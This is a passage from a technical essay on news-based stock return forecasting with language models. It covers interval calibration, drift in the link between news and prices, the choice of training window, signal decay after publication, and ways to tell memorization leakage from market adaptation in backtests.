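which is how far the outcome landed outside the interval, or a negative number if it landed inside. Suppose there are 99 past forecasts and the goal is 90% coverage. Sort the 99 scores and take number 90, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. If that score is 1.5 percentage points, a new interval from −3% to 4% becomes −4.5% to 5.5%.

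The method works because, if the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however bad the original intervals were. Epstein and colleagues tested the method on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time before the adjustment and about 99% of the time after it.

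The guarantee holds only on average. Intervals that meet it could still capture 98% of returns for quiet stocks and 80% for volatile ones. Widening the intervals also doesn't improve the ranking of stocks.

For stocks, the larger problem is the assumption that the new case is like the old ones. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that shuffling past and future cases would not change their probabilities. It is reasonable for estimation questions, which have no particular order, but markets go through calm and volatile periods. If a stock's moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, a 90% interval reaches 3.3% on either side of the average. If the standard deviation then rises to 3%, the same interval contains only 73% of moves, and the shortfall comes when losses are largest.

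Using only recent errors lets the intervals adapt but leaves less data. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past errors, and errors from 99 stocks on a single day aren't really enough, because one piece of market news can make most of those forecasts wrong at once. A fair test of news-based forecasts would therefore adjust the intervals using errors from one period, measure coverage in a later one, and report calm and turbulent weeks separately.

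## How the link between news and prices changes over time

A model trained on old news is useful only if the patterns it learned still hold on the days it forecasts. The link between news and returns can change in several ways, and retraining corrects for only some of them.

### Four kinds of change

A forecast's overall IC can change when the mix of news changes, even if the market reacts to each type of news as before. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* uses the average past return after each type of event as a simple forecast and tests it on Dow Jones headlines from 2004 to 2025. The forecast's IC was 0.050 for news about analyst ratings and 0.013 for news about revenue. If a newswire carried fewer rating changes and more revenue reports, the overall IC would probably fall.

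Words can change meaning. In 2019, "Corona" in a US business headline usually meant a beer sold by Constellation Brands, but by March 2020 it usually meant the coronavirus.

The market's response to the same news can change too. If a company borrows money to buy back its shares, investors may welcome the news when interest rates are near zero but sell the stock when rates are at 5%.

Finally, traders can remove a pattern by using it. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* cites a 2022 study by Martineau, which found that the drift after earnings surprises that Bernard and Thomas found in 1989 has weakened considerably. It also cites Meursault and colleagues (2023), who found that measures built from the text of earnings calls still predicted returns. It is easier to program a trade on a simple earnings surprise than on the text of a call, which may be why the drift after earnings surprises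 faded sooner.

A little arithmetic separates a change in the mix from a change in the response. If *w* is each news type's share of headlines and *d* its average drift, and primes mark the later period, the average drift changes by

Σ (w′ − w)d + Σ w′(d′ − d)

Suppose half the headlines report insider purchases, with a drift of 20 basis points, and half report earnings, with a drift of 2. The average drift is 11 basis points. Later, insider purchases make up only 30% of headlines and their drift has halved to 10, so the average is 4.4. The change in the mix of headlines accounts for 3.6 basis points of the fall, and the smaller drift after insider purchases accounts for the other 3.0.

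In the "pure news" portfolio of Didisheim and colleagues, news about momentum and trading activity was a large theme before the technology bubble burst and then faded, while company guidance grew from a minor theme into the most prominent one. A theme's prominence here is its share of the portfolio's weights, so these shifts reflect changes both in what Reuters wrote and in what was profitable to trade on.

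### How much history to train on

Researchers use three kinds of training window. A fixed window never changes, so a model trained on data from 2010 to 2019 still makes the forecasts for 2026. An expanding window adds each new year and keeps the old ones. A rolling window adds each new year and drops the oldest, so a five-year window for 2026 covers 2021 to 2025.

Old data may mislead, but a short window leaves few examples. Suppose a trader estimates the drift after one type of news by averaging the last *L* years. There are *n* headlines a year, returns vary around the drift with a standard deviation of σ, and the drift shrinks by *c* each year. The average headline is *L*/2 years old, so the estimate is too high by about *cL*/2. The expected squared error is then

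σ²/(nL) + c²L²/4,

which is smallest at L = (2σ²/(nc²))^(1/3). With σ at 300 basis points and *c* at 2, the best window is 7.7 years for a type of news with 100 headlines a year, 3.6 years for one with 1,000, and 1.7 years for one with 10,000. No single window suits both rare and common news.

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that includes the choice of model. A complex model can describe the market better, but it also fits more noise, so it needs a longer history. A longer history contains more outdated data. The paper's method therefore chooses the model and the training window together. It compares candidates two at a time, decides for each pair how much recent data to judge them on, and eliminates the one that performs worse.

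They tested the method on 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, without news. It explained 4.9% of the variation in monthly returns, 14% more than the best single window did, and raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33. (The benchmark is a forecast of zero, so some of the 4.9% may come from predicting that stocks rise on average.)

Results vary more across recessions than the theory suggests. In the 1990 recession the method explained 2.7%, the shortest fixed window explained 0.9%, and the medium and long windows did worse than forecasting zero. But the best long window nearly matched the method in 2001, with 11.7% against 12.5%, and in 2008, with 3.9% against 4.1%, so a crisis alone is not a reason to discard old data.

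### Retraining on news

The forecast from average past returns also gives the clearest comparison of windows for news. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* uses 873 event categories, such as analyst downgrades. Averages for rare categories are noisy, so the average for a category with *n* past headlines gets a weight of n/(n + 200), and the average for its broader group gets the remaining weight.

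| Training data for each test year | IC | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year | 0.0294 | 6.16 |
| Previous three years | 0.0322 | 6.20 |
| Previous eight years | 0.0333 | 6.35 |
| All years since 2000 | 0.0334 | 6.76 |
| All years since 2000 except the latest two | 0.0325 | 6.34 |

One year of training data is too little, but beyond three years the length of the training period hardly matters. Leaving out the two most recent years lowers the information coefficient (IC) by only 0.0009, so the link between news and prices is surprisingly stable. The forecast is also strong compared with regressions on RoBERTa and Llama-2 embeddings of the same headlines, which had ICs of 0.024 and 0.027. Trading costs reduce the Sharpe ratio of the version trained on eight years of data to 2.50, and weighting stocks by company size makes it negative after costs.

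Yet the same study finds that these signals generally weakened between 2004 and 2025. Both findings can be true because an IC depends on the order of the forecasts. If the drift after upgrades falls from 20 basis points to 10, and the drift after downgrades from −24 to −12, a model trained on old data still puts upgrades above downgrades, so it ranks stocks as well as one trained on new data. The signals are weaker because the drift is smaller relative to the noise in returns, and changing the training schedule can't restore it.

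The language model can also become outdated. One test used a version of ChronoGPT trained on text ending in 1999 and refitted only the regression on its embeddings. This model completes a sentence about the world's most valuable company with "United States Steel". Its IC was 0.0190 over 2004 to 2025 and 0.0165 over 2023 to 2025. That was 79% of RoBERTa's IC in the longer period and 77% in the recent one, and 71% and 72% of the IC of Llama-2, whose training text runs to 2022. The 1999 model was weaker in both periods, but its performance relative to the other two barely changed as it aged.

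A model's age matters more for tasks that depend on detail. Brini had models with training cutoffs from 2010 to 2024 match analysts' questions to executives' answers on earnings calls from the second quarter of 2025. When each year's model was built by further training the previous year's, accuracy was 0.25 percentage points lower for each year of age. The 2024 model was right 75% of the time, and the 2010 model was 4 points lower. In a related test on earlier calls, more training on old text didn't improve accuracy, but training on a new year of text did. Newer models did not improve Brini's return forecasts, however, so up-to-date vocabulary seems to matter little for ranking stocks.

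Another approach keeps the language model fixed and uses past returns to update which sources the system retrieves. *Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (2026) reports that this improved predictions about individual events more than fine-tuning the model on returns did, and that fine-tuning added nothing once the retrieval adapted.

Frequent retraining does not guarantee stable performance. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) retrained TimesFM, a general forecasting model, every week on the latest 12 months of data, but the strategy's Sharpe ratio declined steadily from early 2023 to early 2025.

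### Returns after publication

The standard evidence that traders remove patterns comes from McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2013; final version 2016). The study followed 97 variables that academic papers had reported as predictors of stock returns, and compared three periods: the original paper's sample period, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

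McLean and Pontiff found that portfolio returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication than within the sample, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that earned 10% a year in the original paper would have earned 7.4% and then 4.2%. They treat the first 26% as an upper bound on the effect of data mining, meaning patterns that researchers found by luck, because some traders may have learned of a result before it was published. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points, which is 43% of the return that remained before publication, to trading by people who had read the research.

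Later papers also find that returns fall, but they differ on how much of the fall is due to publication. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study of 153 predictors in 93 countries, in which most held up on new data and the strongest weakened after publication. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) compares returns on published predictors across all stocks up to 2005 with those among larger stocks since then. The typical return fell by roughly 85%, though two thirds of the predictors still made money. When small stocks are kept in and only the period changes, the fall is about 60%. Returns after 2005 were lower whether or not a predictor had been published by then, so publication can't be the whole explanation.

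Most of these predictors use accounting or price data, and nobody has followed a large set of published news signals in the same way. The closest recent evidence on how quickly signals weaken also comes from price data. *AlphaAgent* (2025) tested widely known signals on the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized Chinese companies, and their ICs fell from 0.022–0.036 to near zero within five years. The paper attributes much of the decline to crowding but suggests that one set of signals may have overfitted the past. AlphaAgent's own signals kept an IC of about 0.02, but a language model proposed them, so any knowledge it had of the test years may have helped.

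### Effects of language models on prices

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that their GPT-4 strategy's returns fell each year because traders were using language models, but they could not observe who was using them. ChatGPT outages provide a better test. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had models from six providers rate US company headlines from 2023 and 2024 and measured how much the ratings differed. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 0.12% lower return over the following week, excluding the first day. They argue that pessimists find it hard to sell short, so optimists set the price at first and the stock later falls. The effect was 67% smaller during ChatGPT outages.

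An outage doesn't change the company or the headline, so this is good evidence that investors act on chatbots' output, but not that chatbots make prices more accurate. When the models disagreed about earnings news, large companies' prices reacted more slowly on the day, and small companies' prices drifted more afterward if the ratings also differed between time horizons. Abnormal trading volume was also 4.6% higher the next day when providers disagreed more. Adoption of chatbots may speed up the response to clear news and slow it down when the models give conflicting answers.

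Two other studies show where predictability remains. *Track or Follow?* (2026) tested a trading system on news from July 2024 onward. The correlation between the system's judgments and returns peaked on the day of the news and was near zero from the next day. The test has no earlier period for comparison, so these stocks may have reacted this quickly long before ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 to score the outlook for about 7,000 US stocks. The scores predicted returns over the next month (t = 6.02), and the result was stronger for companies that many analysts follow. Lehner and Lopez-Lira conclude that investors pay attention but find it hard to combine scattered information from many documents. However, the test covers only twelve dates, which is a small sample even with thousands of stocks on each.

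*The Information Content of News Embeddings* provides the most informative numbers on adoption, although it was not designed to study the question. It splits each forecast into the company's average forecast over the past year of news and the departure from that average. The departure reflects what is new today, and the table gives its IC with the next day's return.

| Companies | RoBERTa, 2004–2022 | RoBERTa, 2023–2025 | Llama-2, 2004–2022 | Llama-2, 2023–2025 |
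|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Middle | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Largest | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Third with the most news | 0.015 | −0.001 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

The signal weakened among large and heavily covered companies and grew among the smallest ones. Traders who use language models to read news would produce this pattern, because large stocks are cheaper to trade than small ones. But the later period covers only three years, and the study doesn't test whether these changes differ between groups. The decline among large companies could also have begun well before 2022.

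### Four explanations for a strong backtest and weak results

Suppose a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2 in its backtest and 1 afterward. The market may have adapted, but the model may also have memorized the earlier outcomes, the researchers may have picked a lucky version, or the later period may have been unlucky. Each explanation has different implications that researchers can check.

| Explanation | What else should happen | Comparison that would separate it |
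|---|---|---|
| Leakage from training text | Each model gets worse after its own cutoff, and most for famous companies | Models with different cutoffs on the same dates |
| Selection of a lucky model | The winner falls back toward the versions it beat | Every version tried, on the same later dates |
| Market adaptation | All models get worse together, mostly where trading is cheap | One unchanged model before and after traders adopt the method |
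| Chance | Nothing systematic, and results may recover | A longer test or a different market |

Running the same model on different dates, as *Profit Mirage* did with its trading agents, can't tell these apart, since all four explanations predict a fall. Comparing several models on the same dates is much better, and *The Information Content of News Embeddings* does this for Llama-2 and RoBERTa. From 2023, after both models' cutoffs, the IC of the company-average part of Llama-2's forecast fell from 0.0134 to 0.0061, while RoBERTa's rose from 0.0068 to 0.0085. The relative change is

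(0.61/1.34) / (0.85/0.68) = 0.36,

with a 90% interval from 0.21 to 0.68. If only the market had changed, and had affected both models equally, the ratio would be 1. For the part of the forecast that reflects new information, it was 1.23. Memory of how companies fared would sit in the company average, so the study's model attributes 62% of that part's earlier predictive power to memory. One detail doesn't fit. Llama-2's advantage had largely disappeared by 2021, more than a year before its stated cutoff, perhaps because its training data covered the last years thinly.

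A comparison of total returns would not have shown this, because Llama-2's monthly strategy still had the highest Sharpe ratio of the models after the cutoff. Memorization also can't explain the general decline in the daily forecasts. Between 2023 and 2025, the ICs of Llama-2, RoBERTa and the 1999 model were all 11% to 14% below their full-period averages, even though the 1999 model could not have memorized any of the outcomes.

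Researchers can check for selection only if they keep the versions they rejected. If selection alone caused a decline, the winner should lose its lucky advantage on later data while the average of all the versions stays the same. If the average also falls, there is another cause. For example, selection could not explain the fall in the commercial models' scores in the 2026 blinded test.

Adaptation is the hardest to establish. *Trading with the Devil* looked for a break when Google published TimesFM and its successor and found only the gradual decline, but it still concludes that the market absorbed the model's signals. The missing break is weak evidence either way, because some funds may have had similar models before the release and others may have adopted them slowly. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that changes in risk, volatility, trading costs or the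 set of stocks can produce the same decline as crowding. McLean and Pontiff found a more specific sign of adaptation. After a predictor was published, portfolios built on it moved more closely with those built on other published predictors. One would expect this if the same traders started to hold both, and neither luck nor data mining would cause it. They also found that returns fell most for the best predictors, but this is less useful because selection would have the same effect.

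The timing of price reactions to news would be a good test of whether a fixed model's drift forecasts get worse because traders read headlines faster or because the model had relied on memory. If traders read headlines faster, price changes that used to occur as later drift should occur overnight, so the model should predict the overnight move at least as well as before. If the model had relied on memory, its overnight forecasts should get worse too.

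Chance is hard to rule out because Sharpe ratios are noisy. The difference between Sharpe ratios from two periods of *T* years each has a standard error of about √(2/T). A fall from 2 to 1 therefore reaches two standard errors only if each period lasts eight years, and the market may well change for other reasons in that time. Two models trading on the same dates share most of the noise in their returns, so the gap between their Sharpe ratios is less noisy. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, a change of 1 in that gap reaches two standard errors with only 1.6 years on each side of the cutoff. This makes leakage testable within a reasonable time, but it doesn't help detect adaptation, which would reduce both models' returns and leave the gap unchanged.
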